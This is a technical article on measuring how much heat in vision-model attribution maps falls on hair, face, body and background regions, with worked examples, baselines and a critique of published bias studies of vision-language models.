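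Hair can affect an emotion label indirectly, through gender. *When he smiles* summarises seven experiments by Becker and colleagues, in which people identified anger faster and more accurately on men's faces, and happiness on women's. A model trained on human labels could learn the same association, so that long hair makes "female" more likely and "female" makes "happy" more likely. Hair would then influence the label without being evidence of happiness, which is the bias that worries Dogan and colleagues. Hair may bias human viewers in the same way, so an expected region can't simply be whatever influences them.

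*Facial hair may slow detection of happy facial expressions* reports that people detected happy expressions more slowly on bearded faces than on clean-shaven ones. A beard lies inside the face box, so a box-based analysis would count heat on the beard as heat on the face.

### The same background for different labels

A football pitch is good but not conclusive evidence that the people on it are doing sports, because that label describes what is happening in the scene, and the place is part of the scene. The label "nurse", however, describes one person's job. A hospital ward makes "nurse" more likely than "chef", but doctors, patients and visitors are there too. If a model labels a woman in the ward a nurse and a man in the same ward a doctor, the ward doesn't explain the difference, but a badge, a uniform or hair might.

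The expected region therefore depends on the rival label too. Heat on a hospital bed is acceptable on a map for "nurse" minus "chef", but it would be suspicious on a map for "nurse" minus "doctor", where most of the heat should lie on whatever distinguishes the two jobs, such as the badge.

It is safer to write these choices down before looking at any maps, because almost any region can seem reasonable afterwards. For "caring", Dogan and colleagues suggest that heat on the body and face may reflect the expressive nature of caring, and that heat on the background may come from an ambulance or a hospital. Each explanation is sensible, but accepting both leaves hair as the only region where heat could count against the model.

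### Boxes, masks and the remainder

After the analyst chooses the regions, software has to find them in hundreds or thousands of photographs. Dogan and colleagues use RetinaFace, which draws a tight box around each visible face, and a MediaPipe model, which marks hair pixel by pixel. For the body, they take each annotated box in PHASE and lower its top edge to the bottom of the face box.

Rectangles fit faces and bodies badly. An oval that just fits inside a box fills π/4 of it, or about 79 percent, so even a tight face box may be about a fifth hair, neck and background. A box around a player with arms and legs spread may contain more grass than player.

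Cutting the body box at the chin also puts raised arms in the background, along with the racquet in a photograph of a tennis serve. This does little harm for "sports", where the body and the background both count as evidence. It matters more for "happy", because someone cheering with both arms in the air shows the emotion partly through posture, and heat on those arms would look like reliance on the background.

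Dogan and colleagues describe the regions as disjoint, but a fringe lies inside the face box and long hair can hang into the body box. They give no rule for assigning these pixels to a region. Suppose a face box contains 1,600 pixels, 320 of them fringe, and the heat map averages 4 on the fringe and 1 on the rest. The face then averages 1.6 if the fringe counts as face and 1 if it counts as hair.

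The body region has the opposite problem, because it merges things an analyst may want to keep apart. A dress, a necklace, a nurse's uniform and a slumped posture all belong to it. A high body score for "happy" could come from the way a woman stands or from what she is wearing, and relying on her clothes would be a shortcut much like relying on her hair.

RAF-DB, the collection of close-up portraits that Dogan and colleagues use alongside PHASE, has no body region, so its background includes the neck, the shoulders and any visible clothing. The background of a portrait therefore contains different things from the background of a party scene, and comparing their scores directly would be a mistake.

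Regions are harder to define in photographs with several people. Dogan and colleagues keep only the body boxes of people with the emotion or activity in question, so a bystander's body counts as background. They don't describe a similar filter for faces. If they include every detected face, a friend's smile in the party photograph is part of the face region while her arms are part of the background. Their prompt also refers to "the person or people", so the model may be describing the group. Linking each face, hair mask and body to one person, and naming that person in the prompt, would avoid most of these problems.

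A missed face causes a larger error. Followed literally, the procedure would leave the face in the body region in PHASE, because there would be no face box to cut out of the body box, and in the background in RAF-DB. A label that depends entirely on the smile would then appear to depend on the body or the background, so an analyst should drop such images or mark the face by hand.

### Finer regions

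Face parsing assigns a category to every pixel instead of drawing a box. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used the BiSeNet parser to separate skin, nose, eyes, eyebrows, mouth, ears, hair and neck. They had two commercial models edit AI-generated faces to look "gay" or "straight", and trained a classifier on top of CLIP to tell the results apart. They then used integrated gradients to measure how much each part contributed to the classifier's output.

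Hair received about 49 percent of the attribution for female-presenting faces and 22 to 27 percent for male-presenting ones. A face box would have counted part of the hair's share as face. Region size affects these shares, and women's hair often takes up more of the picture, so the difference may partly reflect size. The eight shares add up to one, so they leave out any attribution that fell on clothing or background.

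Parsing lets an analyst choose a narrower expected region for emotions, such as the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. But it divides only the head and neck, so it would separate the woman's lips from her cheeks while leaving the balloons, the cake and the other guests in one background.

Clustering can divide the whole image into regions. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) use DINOv3, a vision model trained without human labels, to compute a feature vector for each image patch. Each patch starts as its own cluster, and the program merges clusters with similar features until the remaining ones differ by more than a set threshold. This gives between 16 and 128 regions, with a median of 48 for everyday photographs. The images are 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which makes 196 patches, so a typical region covers about four.

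To compare ways of dividing an image, Kang and colleagues blocked the VLM's access to different regions and measured how much the log-probability of its output fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. The correlation was 0.70 for the DINOv3 clusters. For K-means, which needs the number of clusters to be set in advance, it was 0.58 with 16 clusters and 0.68 with 64. Random rectangles and a regular grid also did worse than the DINOv3 clusters.

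The analyst still has to choose the threshold. Kang and colleagues set it at 0.5, and report that values below 0.3 produced many small regions with noisy scores, while values above 0.7 merged different objects. Clusters also have no names, so to score hair, the analyst has to decide which clusters are hair, perhaps by comparing them with a parser's mask, but that comparison brings back the parser's mistakes. For photographs of people, a practical compromise is to parse the person and cluster only the background.

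### Errors that differ between groups

Programs that find faces and hair may fail more often for some people than for others. In *FACET*, by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), expert reviewers drew boxes by hand on 32,000 images and recorded attributes such as perceived skin tone and hair type. Detection and segmentation models performed unequally across groups. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people, with pixel-level annotations in 28 categories. They tested models on tasks including face detection, face parsing and person segmentation, and reported biases including lower performance for older people.

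If the model that finds a region makes more errors on one group than another, the difference can look like a bias in the VLM. Suppose a hair model finds 90 percent of the hair pixels on women and 60 percent on men. The other 40 percent of men's hair, along with any heat on it, is counted as part of the face box or the background. The men's scores would differ from the women's even if the VLM used hair in the same way for both.

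General benchmarks can indicate this problem, but they can't give the error rate for a particular hair model on a particular collection. An analyst can measure that rate by outlining the hair by hand in a sample of images from each group and comparing the outlines with the model's masks. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of pixels inside both the outline and the mask divided by the number inside at least one of them. Reporting which region the missed pixels were assigned to is also useful, because hair labeled as face distorts the results differently from hair labeled as background.

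### A face three patches wide

Even when the masks are perfect, the heat map is much coarser than they are. Dogan and colleagues report a 24 by 24 grid, which corresponds to patches of 14 by 14 pixels in an image 336 pixels wide. A face 42 pixels square takes up an eighth of the image's width and, if it lines up with the grid, covers three by three patches. Eight of those lie on the edge of the face, next to hair, neck or background, and only the middle one has face on every side.

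Faces rarely line up this well with the patches. If this one were 7 pixels further right and 7 pixels lower, it would touch 16 patches but fill only four. The other twelve would contain part of the face and part of whatever is next to it. A patch that is half forehead and half hair has a single value in the heat map, so you can't tell which half the value came from.

Enlarging the map adds an error of its own. Dogan and colleagues don't name their method, but a common one is bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches. Along a line between the centres of two neighbouring patches with values $a$ and $b$, the value at a distance of $d$ pixels from the first centre is

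$$v(d) = \Big(1 - \frac{d}{14}\Big)a + \frac{d}{14}\,b$$

and the method does the same in the other direction.

Suppose the nine patches of the face that lines up with the grid have the value 1 and all the others 0. The border between face and hair is 7 pixels from the patch centres on either side, so the interpolated value there is 0.5, and it falls to zero only at the centre of the next patch. After enlargement, 16 percent of the total heat lies outside the face, where the original map had none. A strip of hair 7 pixels thick along the top of the face averages 0.23, compared with 0.84 for the face itself. Interpolation alone therefore makes the hair appear more than a quarter as important as the face.

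For a face 140 pixels wide, the same calculation puts only 5 percent of the heat outside. Leakage therefore makes small faces look more like their surroundings than large faces do. It should reduce the difference between face and hair more in the everyday scenes of PHASE than in the portraits of RAF-DB.

An analyst can avoid this leakage by shrinking the masks to the grid instead of enlarging the heat map. Let $m_{rp}$ be the fraction of patch $p$ that belongs to region $r$, and $L_p$ the heat map's value for that patch. The region's average is then

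$$\bar L_r = \frac{\sum_p m_{rp}\,L_p}{\sum_p m_{rp}}$$

In the example, the strip of hair now averages 0 and the face 1. Patches with mixed contents remain a problem, because each of their regions gets the same value. The analyst can leave out every patch that isn't at least 80 percent one region, but for the shifted face this keeps only four of the 16 patches. (Patches also exchange information inside the model, and changing the masks doesn't undo that.)

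Cropping the photograph around the person would spread the face over more patches. But it would also remove much of the scene, and a model that relied on the balloons might then give a different label.

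## From heat map to regional scores

An analyst can score each region by summing the heat map's values inside its mask or by averaging them over its pixels. The same map can give regions nearly equal scores under one method and very unequal scores under the other.

### Adding up or averaging

Let $L_p$ be the heat map's value at pixel $p$, with no negative values, and let region $r$ contain $n_r$ of the image's $N$ pixels. The region's total heat is $S_r = \sum_{p \in r} L_p$ and its average is $\bar L_r = S_r / n_r$. The mass share $M_r$ is the region's part of all the heat, and the density share $D_r$ is its average divided by the sum of the regions' averages:

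$$M_r = \frac{S_r}{\sum_{r'} S_{r'}} \qquad\qquad D_r = \frac{\bar L_r}{\sum_{r'} \bar L_{r'}}$$

A region's mass share is the fraction of the heat map's total that lies in that region, while its density share measures how strong the map is per pixel there, compared with the other regions. The two are easy to confuse because each adds up to one over the regions.

The difference is clearest on a heat map with the same value everywhere, where a region's mass share is its share of the image's area, $a_r = n_r / N$. Its density share is $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of regions, because all the averages are equal. These scores are the uniform baseline. Dogan and colleagues use density share, so their baseline is 0.25 for the four regions of PHASE and 0.333 for the three regions of RAF-DB.

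For "sports" in PHASE, their density shares are 0.231 for hair, 0.227 for the face, 0.273 for the body and 0.269 for the background. These are averages over many photographs, but suppose they came from a single one, in which the four regions cover 5, 10, 35 and 50 percent of the image. (The areas are invented.) Multiplying each density share by the region's area and rescaling gives the mass share:

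$$M_r = \frac{a_r D_r}{\sum_{r'} a_{r'} D_{r'}}$$

For hair, 0.05 × 0.231 is 0.01155. The four products add up to 0.2643, so hair has 4.4 percent of the heat.

| Region | Area | Density share | Mass share | Average heat relative to the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 5% | 0.231 | 4.4% | 0.87 |
| Face | 10% | 0.227 | 8.6% | 0.86 |
| Body | 35% | 0.273 | 36.2% | 1.03 |
| Background | 50% | 0.269 | 50.9% | 1.02 |

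In this heat map, the average heat per pixel is nearly the same in every region, and half of the total heat lies on the background. The background covers half of the image, so a map with no preference for any region would also put half of its heat there, and that share alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

The last column, mass share divided by area, is often the most convenient number. Its uniform baseline is 1 for every region, and unlike density share, it doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the image. Suppose the analyst splits the background into grass and crowd, each with the same average heat as the original background. The sum of the averages grows by 0.269, so the density share of hair drops from 0.231 to 0.182, even though the map and the hair region haven't changed. The baseline for density share also drops, from 0.25 to 0.2. The mass share of hair stays at 4.4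 percent.

### How a region's size affects its score

A region's mass share grows with its area even if the model uses the region in the same way. If hair covers 8 percent of the image in photographs of women and 3 percent in photographs of men, a uniform map gives women's hair more than twice the mass share of men's. Because of this area confound, the hair shares that Datta and colleagues found for female-presenting and male-presenting faces are hard to interpret without the hair areas.

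Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, use mass share with two regions, an object and its context. If $A$ is the heat map and $O$ is a mask with 1 inside the object and 0 outside, their object volume and context volume are

$$V_O = \frac{\sum (A \odot O)}{\sum A} \qquad\qquad V_C = \frac{\sum \big(A \odot (1 - O)\big)}{\sum A}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the sports photograph, taking the whole person as the object gives 49 percent for the object and 51 percent for the context.

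They compared objects that filled 30 to 50 percent of the image with objects that filled less than 20 percent. The context volumes were similar, and they concluded that an object's size has no marked effect on how a model uses context. The uniform baseline suggests a different reading. If the context volume is 36 percent in both cases, the context's average heat is 0.6 times that of the whole map around a large object, where context covers 60 percent of the image, and 0.4 times around a small object, where it covers 90 percent. Equal context volumes would therefore mean that the context had less heat per pixel around the small objects.

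A related problem appears in tests where the right region is known. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, asked a network questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere has. Only one object matters for such a question. They call its mass share the relevance mass accuracy:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} L_p}{\sum_{p} L_p}$$

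where $G$ is the set of the object's pixels. For heat maps made from plain gradients, the average was 0.49 over all correctly answered questions and 0.82 when the object covered more than 1,000 pixels. Arras and colleagues put the rise down to larger objects making easier questions.

Size alone could explain much of it. The ratio of the heat inside a region to the heat outside is the ratio of the two averages times the ratio of the two areas:

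$$\frac{M_r}{1 - M_r} = \frac{\bar L_{\text{in}}}{\bar L_{\text{out}}} \cdot \frac{a_r}{1 - a_r}$$

On the left, a mass share of 0.49 gives 0.96 and a share of 0.82 gives 4.56. If the object stays equally hot compared with its surroundings, an object a little under five times as large would produce the whole increase. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over many scenes, but it shows how little the map itself has to change.

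Density share avoids this problem on a uniform map, but when heat is concentrated, a large region can dilute a small hot spot. In a version of the birthday party example with the same four areas, the balloons cover 2 percent of the image with a heat of 10, while the face averages 2 and everything else 0.5. The balloons are now five times as hot as the face and have as much total heat. But the background averages only 0.88, because it also includes a lot of wall, and its density share is 0.23, slightly below the uniform baseline. The face's density share is 0.52. An analyst who looked only at density shares would conclude that the face dominates and miss the balloons. The background's mass share wouldn't reveal them either, since at 52 percent it is barely above the background's share of the area. Revealing them would require a finer region drawn around the balloons.

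Small regions also have noisier averages. Hair that covers 5 percent of a 24 by 24 grid fills about 29 patches, compared with 288 for the background. One stray hot patch therefore shifts the average for hair about ten times as much as it would shift the average for the background.

### Positive, negative and absolute values

Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values, but integrated gradients and maps for "happy" minus "sad" contain both signs. Before computing shares, the analyst has to decide what to do with the negative heat. These invented totals for one photograph show how much depends on it:

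| Region | Positive heat | Negative heat | Share of signed total | Share of positive heat | Share of absolute heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0 | −1 | −100% | 0% | 5% |
| Face | 5 | −1 | 400% | 50% | 32% |
| Body | 2 | −1 | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| Background | 3 | −6 | −300% | 30% | 47% |

The signed shares are useless here because the positive and negative heat nearly cancel, leaving a total of 1 to divide by. The undivided signed totals make more sense. With integrated gradients, +4 for the face and −3 for the background would be contributions to the logit that the analyst could report directly.

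The face ranks first on positive heat, which measures how much a region supports the label. Absolute heat measures influence in either direction, and the background ranks first on it, mainly because the background counts against the label. Positive heat is therefore better suited to finding shortcuts to "happy". Absolute heat suits a broader search for anything that affects the result, but a high score on it isn't evidence that the region produced the label.

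Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, use absolute values in their attribution mass ratio:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} |A_p|}{\sum_{p} |A_p|}$$

They built images in which one half determines the network's predicted direction and the other half affects only the raw output's length, which the final step discards. The relevant half should therefore get all the attribution. Grad-CAM applied to the raw output scored 0.498 on one task, 0.281 on another and about 0.75 on a third. The chance level is 0.5 only because $G$ covers half the image. For a face that covers 10 percent of a photograph, the chance level is 0.1, so a score of 0.281 would be nearly three times chance instead of well below it.

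Some methods also give each pixel separate values for red, green and blue, which the analyst has to combine into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best-scoring one for each heat-map method. Those that squared the values did best on mass accuracy, which is unsurprising because squaring gives the largest values a greater share of the total. Suppose a face covers 10 percent of the image and has the value 3, while every other pixel has the value 1. The face's mass share is 25 percent. After squaring, the face has the value 9, the other pixels still have the value 1, and the face's mass share is 50 percent. Because an analyst could double the apparent importance of a face this way, choosing the rule before seeing any scores is safer.

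### From one image to many

Dogan and colleagues compute the shares for each photograph and then average them, so every photograph counts equally. The alternative is to add up the heat over all photographs before computing the shares. Suppose one map has a total heat of 10, with 80 percent of it on the face, and another has a total of 1, with 20 percent on the face. The average of the two shares is 50 percent, but the face has about 75 percent of the combined heat.

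Averaging the shares is usually better, because Grad-CAM's values have no unit and one map's total may be larger than another's for reasons unrelated to the label. However, this gives a map with almost no heat, from an image that barely influenced the label, as much weight as any other. A blur test like the one Xing and colleagues use can identify such images, and the analyst can report the scores with and without them.

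Very different collections of maps can also have the same average scores. An average density share of 0.25 for every region could mean that each map is nearly uniform and shows no preference. It could also mean that a quarter of the maps lie entirely on the face, a quarter on the hair, and so on, in which case each label may rest on a single region. A histogram of the scores would distinguish the two cases.

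The single-photograph example used region areas to convert density shares into mass shares. Average areas cannot be used in the same way to convert average density shares into average mass shares, because the conversion depends on the areas in each image. An analyst who wants both averages has to compute both shares for each image first.

**Missing regions.** Some people are bald or wear hats, and some photographs show no body. In Dogan and colleagues' algorithm, each image's density shares add up to one over the regions it has, so the number of regions, $K$, can vary within a collection. If 80 of 100 photographs have all four regions and the other 20 lack only hair, a uniform map gives the face a share of 0.25 in the 80 and 0.333 in the 20, or 0.267 on average. Hair averages 0.25 over the 80 photographs that show it, or 0.20 over all 100 if the other 20 count as zero.

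The published scores for "sports" add up to exactly 1, as expected if every photograph in the average had all four regions or if missing regions counted as zero. In the second case, the right baseline for hair is lower than 0.25, and the baselines for the other regions are higher.

Missing regions can also create a difference between groups. Suppose the hair model finds no hair in 30 percent of the photographs of men and 5 percent of the photographs of women. On uniform maps, the face's score then averages 0.275 for men and 0.254 for women. Subtracting each image's own baseline, which is one divided by its number of regions, before averaging removes this difference. Mass share doesn't have this problem, because a missing region has no area and no heat, so the other regions keep their scores.

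If every position has a negative sum, Grad-CAM's ReLU turns the whole map into zeros, and both shares become zero divided by zero. Arras and colleagues found such maps for some of their questions and discarded them. Some programs instead add a tiny constant to the denominator, which avoids the error but gives every region a score of zero and lowers all the averages. Replacing the empty map with a uniform one pulls the average scores towards the baseline. For example, if the face's score averages 0.5 in 80 percent of the images and the other 20 percent get the baseline of 0.25, the overall average is 0.45.

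Discarding the empty maps and reporting their number seems best. An empty map shows only that this method found no position with a positive value, and the image may still have had an influence. Reporting the number matters because, if most of the empty maps come from photographs with small or hidden faces, discarding them makes the remaining collection less typical.

### Ratios, ranks and overlap

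Other measures compare one region with everything else, which removes the dependence on $K$. *Analyzing Classifiers* introduced the outside-inside ratio in 2015, dividing the average heat outside an object by the average inside:

$$\mu_r = \frac{\dfrac{1}{N - n_r}\displaystyle\sum_{p \notin r} L_p}{\dfrac{1}{n_r}\displaystyle\sum_{p \in r} L_p}$$

A uniform heat map has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means more heat on the surroundings. For two regions, the density share of the inside is $1/(1+\mu_r)$. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used the ratio to compare a deep network with an older kind of image classifier on 20 object classes. The older classifier generally had higher ratios. Chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants were among the classes where the older classifier used the most context, presumably because they tend to appear in rooms.

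When heat values can be negative, the ratio of average heat outside the object to average heat inside it can become very large if the inside average is close to zero. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, therefore first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the ratio finite but changes its meaning. Suppose a map runs from −1 to 1, with an average of 0.2 inside the object and 0 outside. Rescaling changes these averages to 0.6 and 0.5, so the ratio rises from 0 to 0.83. Methods that produce strongly negative values therefore tend to score closer to 1. On 4,276 images with outlined objects, Nam and Lee report 0.456 for their own method and 0.979 for an existing one, both applied to the network VGG-16, and some of that gap may come from the rescaling.

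**Rank accuracy.** Arras and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the order of the pixels. For a region of $n_r$ pixels, it takes the $n_r$ hottest pixels of the whole map, called $P_{\text{top}}$, and gives the fraction of them that lie inside the region:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top}} \cap r|}{n_r}$$

A few extreme pixels can change a mass share a lot but hardly affect the ranking. Mass accuracy also varied more from question to question than rank accuracy in their tests. Squaring the values of a non-negative map does not change rank accuracy.

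On a nearly uniform map, however, ranking exaggerates tiny differences. If the heat in the sports photograph is constant within each region and the body is slightly hotter than the rest, the hottest 35 percent of the pixels are exactly the body, and its rank accuracy is 1. The background's rank accuracy is 0.30, because the hottest 50 percent of the pixels consist of the whole body and 15 percentage points of background. Yet the density shares of the two regions are nearly equal, at 0.273 for the body and 0.269 for the background.

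**Attention-IoU.** The usual measure of overlap between two outlines, intersection over union, needs a sharp border around the heat. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, propose a version that accepts maps with continuous values. It first rescales each of two maps so that its values add up to one. If $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the rescaled maps, the score is

$$\mathcal{B}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_p \hat A_p \hat B_p}{\sum_p \left(\dfrac{\hat A_p + \hat B_p}{2}\right)^2}$$

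Two identical maps score 1, and two maps that never overlap score 0. For the mask score, $B$ is a region mask shrunk to the size of the heat map. For the heatmap score, $B$ is the heat map of another label on the same image. Both scores are averages over images.

Serianni and colleagues describe the measure as size invariant, which is easy to misread. Their proof shows that the score stays the same when the heat map and the mask grow together. It doesn't show that large and small masks get equal scores from the same heat map, and in fact they don't. On a uniform map every pixel has the value $1/N$, and a mask of area $a$ has the value $1/(aN)$ inside and zero outside. The numerator of the score is then $1/N$ and the denominator is $(3 + 1/a)/(4N)$, so

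$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{4a}{1 + 3a}$$

A uniform map scores 0.17 on a region that covers 5 percent of the image and 0.80 on one that covers half. A mask score of 0.6 would therefore be high for the face in the sports photograph and low for the background.

Regions missing from some images also affect the average scores. The eyeglasses mask has a low average score, even on heat maps for the label "eyeglasses", because the average includes images of people without them.

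Applied to the sports photograph, again with constant heat within each region, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Face | Face, uniform map | Background | Background, uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass share | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Density share | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Outside-inside ratio | 1.18 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Attention-IoU mask score | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
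| Rank accuracy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For rank accuracy, the uniform column assumes that equal pixels are ordered at random. By most measures in the table, the face is slightly cooler than the rest of the picture and the background is slightly warmer. But the background's rank accuracy is well below its baseline, because the body is warmer still. The raw scores for the background range from 0.27 to 0.97, and a reader who saw only those scores could not tell that four of the five measures indicate a nearly uniform map.

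### Stricter baselines than a uniform map

Heat maps are rarely uniform, even when they have little to do with the label. Many are hotter near the centre of the image, where photographers also tend to put faces. A face could therefore score above the uniform baseline just because of its position. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which pointing at the centre did well on tests of whether a map finds an object.

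Borrowed masks can correct for this. The analyst scores one photograph's heat map with the masks from, say, 100 other photographs. The average shows what a face-shaped region in a typical position scores whether or not a face is there. Suppose the face covers 10 percent of the image and has 30 percent of the heat, while borrowed face masks get 24 percent on average. The face's share of the heat is 20 percentage points above the uniform baseline, but only 6 of those points depend on where the face is in this photograph.

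For a fair comparison, the borrowed masks should have about the same area as the real ones, and the analyst should borrow all of a photograph's masks together so that they don't overlap. The method works best when faces appear in different places from one photograph to the next. In close-up portraits like those of RAF-DB, one person's face mask covers nearly the same pixels as another's, so the borrowed score will be close to the real one even if the model relies heavily on the face.

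Another baseline is the heat map of a different label on the same photograph. The regions, their areas and the position of the face are then identical, so none of them can explain a difference. If the face has a density share of 0.40 on the map for "happy" and 0.39 on the map for "sad", the high score for "happy" probably reflects a general preference for faces. If "sad" gives 0.25, the face score is at least specific to the label. The heatmap score of Serianni and colleagues condenses this comparison into one number. But two labels can also draw on different features in the same place, such as the shape of the eyes and the glasses in front of them, and then their maps overlap for good reason. (Maps from a model with randomised weights are a further baseline, which checks whether the heat depends on anything the model has learned.)

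A region that contains no information can still score above zero. When Adhikari and Mopuri replaced the context of each object with black pixels, the context still received more than 30 percent of the heat, and the result was similar with noise or an average colour. They see this as a fault in the heat maps, and it may well be one. But they had selected images in which the context covered more than 30 percent of the pixels, so a map that spread heat evenly, regardless of what the image contained, would also have given the context more than 30 percent in every image.

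### Differences between groups, and their uncertainty

Photographs of women and men may differ in hair length, framing and setting, and each of these affects the scores. Suppose hair has a mass share of 12 percent for women and 5 percent for men, and covers 8 and 3 percent of the image. Heat per unit area is then 1.5 times the image average for women's hair and 1.67 times for men's, so the 7-percentage-point difference in mass share doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on women's hair.

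Subtracting each image's baseline removes some of these differences, and pairing can remove more. The analyst pairs each photograph of a woman with one of a man, choosing photographs with the same label and similar settings and region areas. The analyst then subtracts one hair score from the other in each pair and averages the results. The matching will never be perfect, but any remaining difference is harder to explain by the photographs alone.

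Pairing also gives more precise estimates, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. Zaqy and Bent used it to compare heat-map methods. They trained a network from five random starting points and compared the methods on each of the five trained networks. To score a method, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest and measured how many degrees the network's estimate of an object's orientation changed. Their version of Grad-CAM beat the standard one by 8.78 degrees on average (p = 0.013). In another comparison, the difference was −0.08 degrees, with a 90 percent interval from −0.58 to 0.42. Reporting that interval is more informative than reporting "not significant", because it shows that any difference is probably smaller than 0.6 degrees.

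Dogan and colleagues report standard deviations, which describe how much the scores vary between photographs. They don't show how precisely the average is known. For that, an analyst can use the usual approximate 95 percent interval,

$$\bar D_r \pm 1.96\, \frac{s_r}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar D_r$ is the average density share, $s_r$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of photographs. The face score for "sports" has a standard deviation of 0.150. With 100 photographs the interval would be 0.227 ± 0.029, which includes the uniform baseline of 0.25. With 3,500 it would be 0.227 ± 0.005, which clearly excludes it. The standard deviation would be the same in both cases. Even the narrow interval would only establish that the face is a little cooler than the baseline, and a difference of 0.023 may be too small to matter.

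Scores for two regions of the same photograph are not independent, because density shares add up to one and a high score for the body leaves less for the face. To compare the two regions, the analyst should compute the difference between body and face in each photograph and use the standard deviation of those differences. Photographs that show the same person or event aren't independent either. A bootstrap can account for this by repeatedly drawing people or events at random, with all their photographs, and recalculating the average each time.

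These intervals account only for which photographs were sampled. Changing the layer, the hair model or the rule for missing regions could shift the scores by more than the interval's width. With thousands of photographs it often will, because adding photographs narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the effect of those choices.

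## What studies of people in images have found

The regional scores that Dogan and colleagues published are close to the uniform baseline for every label they tested. They are average density shares, shown here with their standard deviations:

| Label | Collection | Hair | Face | Body | Background | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | PHASE | 0.231 ± 0.135 | 0.227 ± 0.150 | 0.273 ± 0.124 | 0.269 ± 0.170 | 0.25 |
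| Caring | PHASE | 0.231 ± 0.139 | 0.239 ± 0.145 | 0.280 ± 0.090 | 0.250 ± 0.123 | 0.25 |
| Happiness | PHASE | 0.224 ± 0.130 | 0.231 ± 0.174 | 0.270 ± 0.123 | 0.276 ± 0.169 | 0.25 |
| Anger | PHASE | 0.234 ± 0.129 | 0.238 ± 0.156 | 0.277 ± 0.113 | 0.251 ± 0.149 | 0.25 |
| Happiness | RAF-DB | 0.306 ± 0.152 | 0.320 ± 0.204 | – | 0.374 ± 0.225 | 0.333 |
| Anger | RAF-DB | 0.304 ± 0.153 | 0.342 ± 0.201 | – | 0.354 ± 0.220 | 0.333 |

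The largest departure in PHASE is 0.030, for the body in photographs of caring. In RAF-DB it is 0.041, for the background under "happiness". (The scores probably describe the original photographs. The text also mentions heat maps for generated images, but the body boxes come from PHASE's annotations, which generated images don't have.)

Dogan and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from these numbers. They stress that the background contributed most to "happiness" in both collections, and they find the heat on hair especially worrying because hair often correlates with gender. But hair is below the baseline in all six rows and is the lowest region in five of them, so it received less heat per pixel than the rest of the picture.

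Photographs in which the program detected no hair may have lowered hair's scores. If those photographs count as zero and make up 8 percent of the RAF-DB portraits, uniform maps would give hair a score of exactly 0.306. Dogan and colleagues don't report how often the program found no hair, so hair could be above its proper baseline, but only slightly.

The four PHASE rows are also very similar. The face scores 0.231 and 0.238 for the two emotions, and 0.227 and 0.239 for the two activities. It should score higher for emotions if the model judged emotions by the face and activities by the body and the surroundings. Each row covers different photographs, so this is a rougher check than comparing two labels on the same photograph, but it suggests that the average scores have little to do with the label.

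### How much a gap of 0.041 means

The accuracy results that Dogan and colleagues report cover 4,561 happy photographs from RAF-DB. If about as many went into the regional average, the standard error of the background score, which measures how precisely we know the average, is

$$\frac{0.225}{\sqrt{4561}} \approx 0.0033$$

and the gap of 0.041 is about 12 standard errors. The luck of which photographs the collection contains can't explain a gap like that.

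However, the gap is small compared with the differences between photographs, at 0.18 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the background scores above the baseline in only about 57 percent of the portraits. This is weak evidence that the model relies on the background, and it is weaker still because the background of these close-ups includes necks and shoulders.

Face scores vary widely between portraits, which the average doesn't show. The score for "happiness" in RAF-DB has a standard deviation of 0.204, whereas it would be close to zero if every map were nearly uniform. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a sixth of the portraits score above 0.52 and another sixth below 0.12. Dogan and colleagues are therefore right that heat is not consistently on the face. They print four example maps, two concentrated on the face and two on hair or background, and a collection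 this varied would contain many of both kinds.

The average could conceal a real shortcut in some of the portraits. If the background had a score of 0.7 in 11 percent of the portraits and exactly a third in the others, the average would also be 0.374. Noisy maps unrelated to what the model used could produce the same average. One could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the portraits with high background scores lose their label when the background changes.

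### Does hair explain the demographic drift?

Dogan and colleagues computed the regional scores to help explain a result from another experiment. They built a loop in which LLaVA-NeXT describes the emotion or activity in a photograph and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws a new picture from the description. They ran the loop once for each photograph and compared the people in the original with those in the new picture.

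The people changed a lot. Among happy images in RAF-DB, the female-presenting share rose from 59.14 to 91.96 percent. The share of people aged 40 or over fell from 24.98 to 7.86 percent, and the Asian-presenting share fell from 16.37 to 0.65 percent. (Dogan and colleagues give the same two gender percentages for happy images in PHASE, but their own counts there work out at about 50 and 77 percent.)

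Part of the change may come from the labelling. The gender labels for the original photographs come from human annotations, while LLaVA-NeXT labels the generated ones. If LLaVA-NeXT tends to answer "female", the measured rise will be too large. This tendency could hardly explain the whole rise, because the model would have to mislabel most of the men. Running LLaVA-NeXT on the original photographs too would show how much the labelling contributes.

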